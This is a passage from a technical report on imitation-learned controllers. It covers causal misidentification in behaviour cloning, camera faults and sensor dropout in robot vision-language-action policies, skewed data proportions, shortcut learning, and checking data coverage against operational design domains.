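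They call this causal misidentification. The cloned policy fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. Testing on held-out expert data does not reveal the error, because the light and the braking occur together there too. This correlation breaks down only when the network chooses the actions.

Giving a network its own past actions as input causes the same problem as showing it the brake light. Suppose a one-minute drive contains a single stop, and the car records twenty times a second whether the driver is braking. Braking changes from off to on once and back once, so a rule that repeats the previous action is right in 1,198 of 1,200 records, or 99.8%. When the rule controls the car, it starts with the brake off and never brakes.

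De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as networks without it, or never reached it. In Pong, they had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points.

The paper also reproduces earlier results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's past positions had a better validation score than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needing 2.9 interventions against 1.3. Both collision counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the controlled tests.

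To find the harmful inputs, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, then search for the subset that the expert responds to. They do this either by querying the expert on states where the subsets disagree or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither expert queries nor rewards, but they must be able to set the plant's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influenced the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) takes the previous action as the known source of the problem and trains the controller without interacting with the plant. Swamy and colleagues prove that ruling out this failure requires such interaction,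 so they doubt that purely offline remedies can have strong guarantees.

### When memory recovers a hidden condition

Past observations can still reveal what no single observation shows. If the car slows less than usual after a touch of the brakes, the road is probably slippery. Swamy and colleagues study hidden conditions that stay fixed for a whole run, such as the road surface on a short trip. They find that memory is enough if the observations eventually identify the hidden condition and the controller can recover from mistakes it makes before then.

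Even then, behaviour cloning can misuse the memory. One of their test problems has five levers, and the same one is correct throughout a run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees the expert's pulls and a noisy signal after each pull, but not which lever is correct. When it acts on its own, it has to start with a guess.

The cloned learner goes wrong because it treats every past action, including that guess, as the expert's. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and the signal is right 90% of the time. If the learner pulls a wrong lever and receives a negative signal, the signal counts 9 to 1 against that lever compared with any other. But the pull itself, mistaken for the expert's, counts 96 to 1 in favour. The learner therefore favours the wrong lever by more than 10 to 1 and pulls it again. After 2,000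 steps, learners stuck in this pattern, which the paper calls latching, were still right only one time in five, no better than chance.

A learner trained on its own runs, as in DAgger, learns that its own pulls carry no information about the correct lever, so it relies only on the signals. It matched the expert wherever the signals made that possible. Cloning also improved when the expert made more mistakes. If the expert is right only half the time, a pull is only 4 to 1 evidence that the lever is correct, and a negative signal outweighs it.

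The same pattern appeared in simulated running robots when only the expert knew the target speed. Giving the learner the last five time steps made behaviour cloning worse on average. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply, and its actions eventually came closer to the expert's.

DAgger's guarantee covers average performance over a very long run, so it doesn't rule out early mistakes. In the wet stop, the first mistake may put the car across the line. A careful controller would touch the brakes earlier to test the grip, but a driver who already feels the wet road has no reason to demonstrate this test, and would not recommend it when asked for the right action during DAgger training. Memory also fails when the condition changes faster than evidence about it accumulates, as with patches of ice in the shade. Even a long memory is little help if the car has been driving at constant speed on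 a straight road, which reveals almost nothing about grip.

A compressed memory may also lose the relevant evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose the safe action. For example, a model trained at low speed on dry and wet roads could drop road grip from its memory because the car stopped in time on both.

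### Cameras that fail, move or lag

A sensor fault during operation is easier to study than an unrecorded variable, because researchers can switch the sensor off. Recent tests mostly use vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robots usually have a scene camera, which views the whole workspace, and a wrist camera near the gripper.

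In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) made one camera go black or repeat an old image. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated table-top tasks, and π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes trials of π0.5 on another real arm, with the scene camera's images blacked out or delayed by one planning cycle. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), simulated cameras moved. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel. They then gave it a 10% chance of losing all images each time it planned a new batch of actions.

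| Test | Fault | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| π0.5, simulation (Suh and colleagues) | Scene camera black | 95.3% | 23.3% |
| | Scene camera frozen | 95.3% | 2.7% |
| | Wrist camera black | 95.3% | 21.3% |
| | Wrist camera frozen | 95.3% | 0% |
| π0.5, real arm (Suh and colleagues) | Scene camera black | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | Scene camera frozen | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| | Wrist camera black or frozen | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 each |
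| π0.5, real arm, pick and place (*LIBERO-VPro*) | Scene camera black | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | Scene camera late | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| π0.5, real arm, moving a box (*LIBERO-VPro*) | Scene camera late | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| X-VLA, simulation (*LIBERO-MAX*) | Camera moved by a quarter of the full test shift | 68.2% | 36.0% |
| Two-armed robot (Shikada and colleagues) | All cameras drop out at random | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

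The real-robot tests gave conflicting results about the scene camera. The robots and tasks differed, and with ten trials each, the exact rates are uncertain. Proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position and gripper, may also explain the conflict. When Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 without it, the real arm failed in all ten trials with a black scene-camera image.

A frozen image did more harm than a black one in most of these tests. A frozen image looks valid, so for about the first second in simulation the commands stayed almost the same as with working cameras. By the third or fourth second with the wrist camera frozen, they were almost unrelated to the normal commands. π0.5 displaced other objects in 42.7% of simulated runs with the wrist camera frozen, compared with 5.3% when it was black from the start, although success was low with both faults.

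Because of feedback, late readings are harmful even when each one is accurate. Suppose a controller removes 80% of the deviation it measures at each step. With current measurements, 20% of the deviation is left after one step. If the measurements are one step old, the deviation swings from side to side, and the swings shrink by only about 11% a step. If they are two steps old, the swings grow by about 8% a step, even though the controller and the plant are the same.

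Moving a camera changes every image the controller receives. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a real robot from several viewpoints and tested it from others. On a headphone-stand task, ordinary multi-view training succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, while a method that also trained the network to choose the same action from different views succeeded in 14 of 30. The second method succeeded in all 30 trials of a task that required moving a laptop lid. The remaining failures occurred partly because depth was hard to judge from the new viewpoint.

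In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), each camera covered a direction in which the other was weak. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to 40–65% for the four policies tested, and without the arm camera, sideways errors reached 30–45%.

For driving, *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) compared a planner's predicted path with the recorded one. With only the front camera, the average error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 m and the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, the error was 2.76 m and the collision rate 1.83%. These figures probably understate the danger, because the planner was tested on recorded drives rather than in a closed loop. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports that planning also gets worse when the camera is in an unfamiliar position. Adding estimates of depth and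 geometry reduced this decline for most changes in position, most clearly when the camera was tilted or at a different height.

### Training with sensors removed at random

Developers can include sensor faults in the training data by blanking inputs at random, a technique called sensor or modality dropout. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with a black frame in 20% of the training samples. The table shows π0.5's success rates in simulation, in percent, averaged over one or two training runs.

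| Camera blanked in training | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either, half as often each | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

The success rate with working cameras did not fall. The recovery also shows that the remaining inputs had held enough information for most runs, but the original training had never required the network to rely on them alone. Training for one camera's failure did not protect against the other's, and training on black frames only partly prepared the network for frozen ones.

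A controller that keeps moving on its remaining inputs can do more harm than one that stalls. In a version without proprioception, wrist training raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of time steps when the wrist camera was frozen, and the robot still never completed the task.

In the experiment by Shikada and colleagues, random removal hurt performance far more. It blanked a whole kind of input (images, motor currents or the instruction) in up to 60% of samples, and the robot then succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all inputs working, compared with 14 after ordinary training. Their method measures which input the network attends to most, blanks that one, and rewards evenly spread attention. It succeeded in 15 of 30 trials both with and without image loss, but failed all five attempts to close a zipper with working cameras, a task that ordinary training had completed three times.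 The random version also lacked the reward for even attention, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Hiding an input during training can help even when the sensor never fails. *SLA* (2026) hid the robot's own state in a share of training samples and then tested with all inputs present. Average success was 38.1% when the state was never hidden, 79.2% when it was hidden in 25% of samples, and between 53.9% and 61.9% at higher shares. The paper explains the gain much as de Haan and colleagues would, by arguing that the state lets a network replay the demonstrated path without using visual input. In *La-JEPA* (2026), blanking either camera during training, instead of only the wrist camera, raised success under changed viewpoints from 11.4% to 43.8%, although the training had not simulated moved cameras.

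Sensor dropout during training cannot replace information that the remaining sensors don't carry. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) trained two image networks for a simulated robot while randomly disabling its cameras and laser range finder. When both cameras failed, the success rate still fell from 85.2% to 44.6% for one network and from 86.6% to 56.6% for the other. They trained each network only once, so the exact figures may differ if the training is repeated.

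A system can also detect the fault and change the input without retraining. Suh and colleagues detected black or exactly repeated images and replaced the network's internal representation of them with an average over normal images. When the scene camera was frozen from the start, this raised success from 9 to 102 of 150 runs. When the wrist camera went black during grasping, the same replacement lowered success from 115 to 76 runs, so detecting a failed sensor is not enough to determine what the controller should do next.

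### Signs of an unrecorded variable

Nobody can blank a sensor that was never installed, and measures of coverage will not show that it is missing. Let o stand for the recorded inputs, a for the action and w for the hidden variable. The log can reveal only the combined frequencies

p(o,a) = Σ p(w) p(o|w) p(a|o,w),

where the sum runs over all values of w. Many different choices of the terms on the right give the same total. A log in which drivers brake early because of rain can be identical to one in which they brake early on a whim 20% of the time. Any measure computed from o and a gives the same result for both.

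Counting the records for each situation can't reveal whether a log covers the range of a variable it doesn't record. Suppose a log has 1,000 records for every combination of speed, light and distance to the stop line, but doesn't record whether the road was wet. The counts are the same whether 200 of each thousand records came from wet roads or none did.

The recorded variables alone can't prove that an unrecorded variable influenced the experts, but they can provide evidence of it. One sign is that experts act differently in the same recorded situation. If a driver's braking point normally varies by about 3 m, records at 40 m and 65 m form two separate groups. The cause might be two drivers with different habits, which the names in the log would show. If the same driver appears in both groups, comparing the dates with weather records is a sensible next step. If braking points normally vary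 by 15 m, the two groups merge and no longer provide this evidence.

Errors that cluster by site or shift are another sign. Suppose the log covers 50 shifts with 20 stops each, and it rains throughout ten of them. A network that always brakes at 45 m brakes on average 20 m later than the driver in the ten wet shifts and 5 m earlier in the others. If wet and dry stops were mixed at random, a shift's average error would have a standard deviation of 2.2 m, so an average of 20 m would be nine standard deviations from zero. The clustering shows that something differed between shifts, but that could be a new driver or a dirty lens rather than rain.

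Both signs appear only if the hidden variable varies within the log. If every recording car had new tyres and the same camera mount, tread depth and camera position would cause no scatter and no clusters, and the first change in either would come when the controller was in use. Camera position doesn't have to go unrecorded, because calibration files can include it. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) uses such files to compute the difference between two camera arrangements and finds that this difference is systematically related to changes in performance, though in perception rather than control. But many large robot data sets lack reliable calibration or never recorded the camera parameters, according to *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025).

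Developers have to look outside the log for quantities that never varied. In a hazard analysis, they can list what the expert relied on, including sounds, vibration, the weather forecast and knowledge of the route, and check each item against the recorded channels. Experts may not be aware of everything they use, so it also helps to have them drive in a simulator or on a closed track with only the recorded sensor signals available. If a driver who sees only the camera image and the speed starts to overshoot when stopping on wet roads, the log lacks something the driver needs. Once developers have identified wetness as relevant, they can record it with a rain sensor or through the wiper setting and add it to the declared parameters against which they check the data.

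## Data in the wrong proportions

After installing a rain sensor, developers may find that only 1% of the drives in the log took place on wet roads. The data then include wet roads, and the controller can detect them, but it may still handle them badly. Suppose it always succeeds on dry roads and fails on 40% of wet drives. With the log's mix of weather, its success rate is

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 60% = 99.6%.

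A test set drawn from the same log has the same mix, so it gives the same high success rate. Out of 1,000 test drives, about ten are wet and about four of those fail. A test of 200 drives has a 45% chance of containing no failures. In a region where 30% of drives are wet, the controller's success rate would be 88%.

The worse controller can also have the higher average. A second controller that never fails in the wet but fails on 1% of dry drives would succeed on 99.0% of drives in the log's mix, so developers who go by the average would reject it. In the rainy region, it would succeed on 99.3% of drives.

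### Rare conditions in the training loss

Training minimises a similar average, here 0.99 times the loss on dry roads plus 0.01 times the loss on wet ones. So a change to the network that lowers the dry-road loss by one unit lowers the average as long as it raises the wet-road loss by less than 99 units.

A large network that receives the rain sensor's reading doesn't have to make this trade, because it can fit both conditions, but it still has to learn about wet roads from a hundredth of the data. If each training step uses 128 examples picked at random, 28% of the steps include no wet road. A network with no sign of wetness in its inputs can't avoid the trade. In the earlier braking example, where 20% of the records were wet, the best single braking distance was 45 m. If only 1% are wet, it is 40.25 m, and braking starts almost 25 m too late on every wet road.

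### Two meanings of "representative"

Safety engineers who ask for representative data usually want it to mirror operation, the sense defined in the first section. Others want enough examples of every dangerous condition, however rare it is on the road. This second sense is closer to completeness, but it requires a certain number of examples of each condition, whereas a few may be enough for completeness.

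The main argument for mirroring is that the success rate on a mirrored test set estimates the success rate in use without correction. If the test drives are a random sample of operation, this is true even for conditions that nobody recorded, such as tyre wear. Mirroring also helps when an observation is ambiguous. Suppose a road looks shiny on 90% of wet drives and 10% of dry ones. If 1% of drives are wet, a shiny road is wet only 8% of the time. In a training set with equal numbers of wet and dry drives, a shiny road is wet 90% of the time, so a controller trained on that set would brake for rain far too often.

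The argument for more examples of dangerous conditions is that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of trials in that condition, not on their share of all trials. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails on fewer than 1% of wet drives, a test needs 299 wet drives without a failure. The frequency of a condition is also a poor guide to how much harm a failure in it would do.

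One data set can meet both demands only if it is large enough. If fast driving on ice makes up 0.1% of operation, a test set that mirrors operation needs about 299,000 drives to include 299 such drives. If only 10,000 drives can be collected, it would include about ten. Raising that number to 299 would make fast driving on ice about 3% of the data, thirty times its real share. A carmaker with a large fleet may be able to collect 299,000 drives, but a robotics laboratory that records each demonstration by hand probably can't.

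Developers can avoid the conflict by testing each condition separately and combining the results, but only for conditions labeled in the log. A test with 500 dry and 500 wet drives would measure the 40% failure rate in wet conditions quite precisely, and weighting the two success rates by 0.99 and 0.01 would still give an overall success rate of 99.6%.

### Importance weighting and its cost

Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual examples. Let p(x) be the share of condition x in the target distribution and q(x) its share in the data. Each example gets the weight

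w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

and the weighted average loss over n examples is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) L(xᵢ).

On average, condition x contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × L(x) to this result. The q(x) cancels, so the contributions sum to the average loss under the target distribution. The weight p(x)/q(x) is a density ratio, like the one for untried actions, but it is taken over conditions instead of states and actions.

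The cost is a larger random error, because a few examples with large weights dominate the average. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. If losses vary about equally in every condition, it is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The motorway log from the first section had 1,000 hours of driving, mostly fast and dry. Weighting it to match the target gives each fast dry hour a weight of 0.5 and each slow wet hour a weight of 6. If each hour counts as one independent example, the effective sample size is 428 hours. More extreme corrections reduce the effective sample size further. For example, raising the share of wet roads from 1% to 50% gives each wet example a weight of 50 and reduces 10,000 examples to an effective 396.

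Weighting may also help a neural network less than the formula suggests. A network that fits every training example exactly has zero loss whatever the weights are, so the weights can't determine what it does between the examples. If there are only 100 wet examples, large weights may make the network memorise them.

### When average success rises and hard cases get worse

A policy's average success rate can rise during training while its performance in some situations gets worse. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured this in robot policies that learn from demonstrations. They trained a separate policy for each of five tasks from the MimicGen simulation benchmark, such as cleaning up a mug and threading, using 200 demonstrations per task. They also trained one π0.5 model on 65 tasks from another simulator, RoboCasa, using 100 demonstrations per task.

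Their measure, pass@k, is the share of starting conditions from which at least one of k attempts succeeds. These policies choose actions partly at random, so repeated attempts from the same start can turn out differently. If q is the chance that one attempt from a given start succeeds, pass@k is the average of

1 − (1 − q)^k

over all starts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A high k gives more weight to hard starts, because a start with even a small chance of success usually produces one success in many attempts.

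Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time from one start and 20% of the time from another. After more training, the rates are 75% and 0%. Averaged over the two starts, pass@1 has risen from 35% to 37.5%, but pass@10 has fallen from 95% to 50%.

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in both simulators, and pass@k peaked earlier in training for higher values of k. On the 3-Piece Assembly task, pass@1 rose from 29.9% to 32.8% between epochs 400 and 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while pass@10 fell from 63.9% to 59.1%. On the threading task, they made 32 attempts from each of 500 starts. Late in training, the share of starts with no successes and the share with many successes both grew.

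They also tested using a policy to generate new training data. For two tasks, they took an early and the final version of the policy, both with similar pass@1, and ran each for the same number of attempts. They then added each version's successful attempts to a separate copy of the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on each set.

| Task | New policy's data from | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
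| Threading | Early version | 37.1% | 88.6% |
| Threading | Final version | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Mug Cleanup | Early version | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Mug Cleanup | Final version | 50.2% | 86.6% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the new data, since the successes of a policy that fails from hard starting conditions cover fewer conditions. Collecting only successes can therefore make a data set's proportions worse with each round.

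The paper uses "coverage" to mean pass@k at high k, which is the share of starting conditions the trained policy can solve at all. So far, this report has used the word to describe the data instead. A policy with high pass@32 can still be unsafe to use, because a car gets only one attempt at a bend.

The decline probably occurs because the policies increasingly fit their particular demonstrations. When Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the policies' predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Late in training, the error on unseen demonstrations grew most for observations with few similar examples in the training set. This suggests that performance declines first in rare situations, though some starts may also be hard for other reasons. The decline was generally smaller with 500 demonstrations than with 200.

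On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, an early version beat the final one by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5, so even the average success rate did not keep rising. This test used only 20 starts, with five attempts from each.

### Variety against quantity

If some conditions have too few examples, the simplest response is to collect more data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) tested which kind to collect by recording over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and varying the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations.

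Extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. When each environment had its own object, performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per environment. With four objects in each of 16 environments, about 6,400 demonstrations did no better than 800. Adding environments still helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues then trained policies for four tasks using 32 environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring water, 92.5% at placing a computer mouse, 87.5% at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger. The success rate for pouring varied across the eight environments, with a standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points.

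The recipe also depends on the model. The policies used an image network pretrained on a large collection of other images. On the pouring task, they scored 0.90 out of 1, but only 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch on the robot data. According to the fitted trend, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object. Lin and colleagues fitted the trend to only six points and did not test this prediction.

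Later studies also found that variety helps, but by different amounts. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), increasing the number of training objects from 10 to 100 raised success on unseen objects from 26.84% to 42.22%, with diminishing returns beyond about 75 objects. A hundred objects were not enough for a prosthetic hand, although 32 had been enough for a gripper. *EgoVerse* (2026) varied the number of scenes while keeping the total hours of human recordings fixed. For folding clothes, more scenes improved results on scenes from other laboratories, especially when the total hours were low.

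The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence consistently favours variety but doesn't yet support a universal rate of improvement. Success rates on real robots are imprecise because they come from tens or hundreds of trials, and few experiments have varied the quantity and variety of data independently.

### Data sets made of separate parts

Training data can contain each factor in the right proportion but still combine the factors in the wrong proportions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. The training set contained both movements equally often, but each occurred more often with one background colour. Against the white background, which usually appeared with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally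 even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. After a method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible and the researchers rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%.

The robot had learned to rely on the background, much as a network may rely on the dashboard light in the previous section. Robotics researchers call this a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces shortcuts to the way researchers assemble large robot data sets. Open X-Embodiment, for instance, has over a million episodes, but different laboratories recorded its parts separately, each with its own scenes and camera positions. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one part. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from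 a different part of the collection.

They use normalised mutual information to measure how much an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about the task. It ranges from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. For two equally large parts that share no viewpoints or tasks, it is

4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, one for the viewpoints and one for the tasks in each part. Entropy measures variety in bits, so one possibility has 0 bits and four equally common ones have 2. If each part has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four viewpoints and four tasks in each part, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. The viewpoint still reveals which part an example came from, but it no longer reveals which of the four tasks to perform.

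Sharing viewpoints and tasks between the parts reduces the measure further, but the size of the reduction depends on their proportions. Suppose both parts contain viewpoints A and B and tasks A and B. In the first part, 99% of the examples have viewpoint A and, independently, 99% have task A. In the second part, the shares are reversed. The measure is then 0.86, so the viewpoint is still a good guide to the task. Xing and colleagues' upper bound for overlapping parts is 0 here, because a viewpoint counts as shared however rare it is in one of the parts. The bound therefore can't hold in general when the shares are this unequal.

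In a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues paired each of two objects with a different camera viewpoint. They fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on these data and then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The table gives the success rate after the swap and a shortcut score, where 0 means the policy never followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Success after the swap | Shortcut score |
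|---|---:|---:|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 20% | 0.6 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |
| The same two objects, plus computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |

Adding the third object improved the results even though the new demonstrations didn't include either of the swapped combinations. They showed the same object and instruction from both viewpoints, so the viewpoint no longer determined the task. The experiment didn't test adding the same number of demonstrations of the old pairs, so some of the gain could come from having more data. But the shortcut score fell to zero, which suggests that the connection between the viewpoints mattered more.

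The model also affects how strongly a policy relies on a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test in simulation with several vision-language-action models. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, showed no shortcut behaviour on the same data. Replacing the part that processes images and language generally made it worse, even when the replacement scored higher on general benchmarks. A version of SmolVLA without pretraining on robot actions also avoided the shortcut but succeeded less often than the full model on the swapped tasks, so ignoring a misleading cue is not enough to complete the task.

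Changing the training method can also help. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which a standard model never completed the requested task after the swap and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The paper's method trains the policy to predict future features that stay the same when the viewpoint, lighting or background changes. It raised success to 58% and reduced the shortcut score to 0.05. The network that supplies these features learned them from recordings with artificially altered images, so variety in the data still contributed.

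A high success rate doesn't rule out a shortcut. *PerturBot* (2026) points out that a policy may improve because it uses the relevant evidence or because it follows the shortcut more consistently.

### When more data closes the gap

These results support collecting more of the same data when the data contains some examples of a condition, but too few, and the condition is not correlated with something irrelevant. If 1% of drives are on wet roads, a log of 1,000 drives has about ten wet drives and a log of 100,000 has about 1,000. Wet roads have the same weight in the average loss in both logs, but the larger log gives a sufficiently large network many more wet-road examples to learn from.

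*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a gain of this kind. Its training data came from 5,000 simulated environments with 12,400 object categories. With the environments and objects unchanged, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 25,000 and then 50,000 kept improving the robot's ability to pick things up. This is compatible with the results of Lin and colleagues, which levelled off at 50 demonstrations per environment, because 50,000 demonstrations are only ten per environment. With the total fixed at 50,000, however, variety in shapes and interactions seemed to matter more than the visual variety that additional environments provided.

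Pooling data from different sources can also improve a model's performance. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that training on the combined data from 22 robots in Open X-Embodiment raised a model's success on a set of "emergent" skills from 27.3% to 75.8%. The separate parts of that collection can encourage shortcuts, but they can still teach skills that a single robot's data would not.

*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) trained a robot arm on a coffee-machine task and found that more data did not make up for a lack of varied objects. When the demonstrations used only one mug and one machine, success levelled off at 10–12% with human-controlled demonstrations and at 36–38% with generated ones, which stopped helping after 660 episodes. When the generated episodes varied the objects, success kept improving up to 2,000 episodes. More of the same data also does not help with a condition that the collection process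 never records.

Too little or too much variety in the movements themselves can reduce a robot's success. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), demonstrations that all followed nearly the same path left the robot unable to recover from unfamiliar starts, but too many different paths made it unclear which movement was right. With larger data sets, more consistent demonstrations worked better, because the data already contained more starting positions. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generated demonstrations automatically, also found that success was highest at an intermediate level of variety.

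Adding variety to an irrelevant factor can make a policy worse. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on swapped combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

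## Checking data against declared operating conditions

Developers can look for missing and under-represented conditions before training only if an operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions that matter. To check a data set against an ODD, developers turn the ODD into parameters with ranges and divide each range into bins. They then count the data in each bin and combination of bins, and compare the proportions with a target distribution.

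To check a data set against an operational design domain (ODD), developers turn the written domain into parameters with ranges and divide each range into bins. They then check which bins and combinations of bins contain data, and compare the proportion of data in each with a target distribution.

### From a written domain to bins

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, turn vague conditions such as "light rain" into measurable ones for a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes through a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an event down into the events that can produce it. The conditions behind those events, including fog, poor light and a wet surface, become parameters with numerical limits. Rain is light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm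 an hour, and the densest of five classes of fog has a visibility under 60 m. A decision tree can then learn from simulated runs where the car stayed safe, and the results can be used to adjust the limits.

Bin width affects every later result. If one speed bin runs from 0 to 50 km/h, a log containing only crawling traffic counts as covering the whole range. If each bin is 1 km/h wide, the number of combinations soon exceeds what any fleet could record. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) recommend narrower bins for parameters that have more influence on safety. They also reduce the number of combinations before measuring coverage, by merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and by removing physically impossible combinations.

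### Counting combinations

Suppose the ODD of the lane-keeping car has six parameters (speed, road friction, bend radius, light, fog and traffic), each with five levels. There are 15 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, and 20 triples of parameters with 125 combinations each. Twenty-five well-chosen test cases can cover every pair of values.

| | Total | Covered by 25 well-chosen cases |
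|---|---:|---:|
| Single values | 30 | 30 |
| Pairs of values | 375 | 375 |
| Triples of values | 2,500 | 500 |
| Full combinations | 15,625 | 25 |

The levels of each parameter are numbered from 0 to 4. Each of the 25 choices of a and b from these numbers gives one case, in which the six parameters are a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, modulo 5. The values of any two parameters determine a and b, so each pair of values for two parameters occurs in exactly one case. Each case contains 20 triples. No two cases share a triple, because they would then share a pair, so the cases cover 25 × 20 = 500 triples.

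A recorded log covers pairs of levels much less efficiently. Twenty-five cases drawn at random, with every level equally likely, would cover about 240 of the 375 pairs. The levels are far from equally likely in real driving. If ice and dense fog each occur independently in 1% of records, they occur together in one record out of 10,000.

Pairwise coverage assumes that every failure depends on the values of at most two parameters and occurs whatever the others are. The J-turn controller that always failed when it started after 0.5 seconds fits this assumption, since a single value was enough to cause the failure. The slide in the wet bend doesn't, because it takes a wet road, a high speed and a tight bend together. If only one triple of levels leads to the slide, the 25 cases have a one in five chance of including it. Covering every triple takes at least 125 cases, which a similar construction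 achieves.

One test case per combination of binned operating conditions is enough only if the controller behaves the same way throughout those bins and every time it operates in them. One record per combination is even less adequate for training, because a network may need dozens of examples to learn what to do.

### 1.97 million rows from simulated near-collisions

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied these checks to neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One system advises climbing or descending, and the other advises turning. The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, each describing an encounter at one instant. The rows record how the finished systems behaved in tests and were not used to train the networks. The researchers had not designed the simulations to cover the ODD.

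The vertical system has five inputs: the altitude difference between the aircraft, the two climb rates, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced the other aircraft's climb rate and the previous advisory to one bin each, which left 192,000. The rows fell into 6,455 of these, or 3.36%. Successive rows from one encounter are nearly alike, which probably explains why so many rows covered so few combinations.

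They then removed encounters that they judged harmless. The simulated intruder flies level and the aircraft can climb or descend by at most 53 feet a second, so it can come within 100 feet of the intruder only if the altitude difference is at most

100 + 53.3 × (seconds to closest approach) feet.

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. Encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically were also removed. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data filled 2,001, or 2.62%. The program lists the empty combinations, and developers can turn each into a new simulation.

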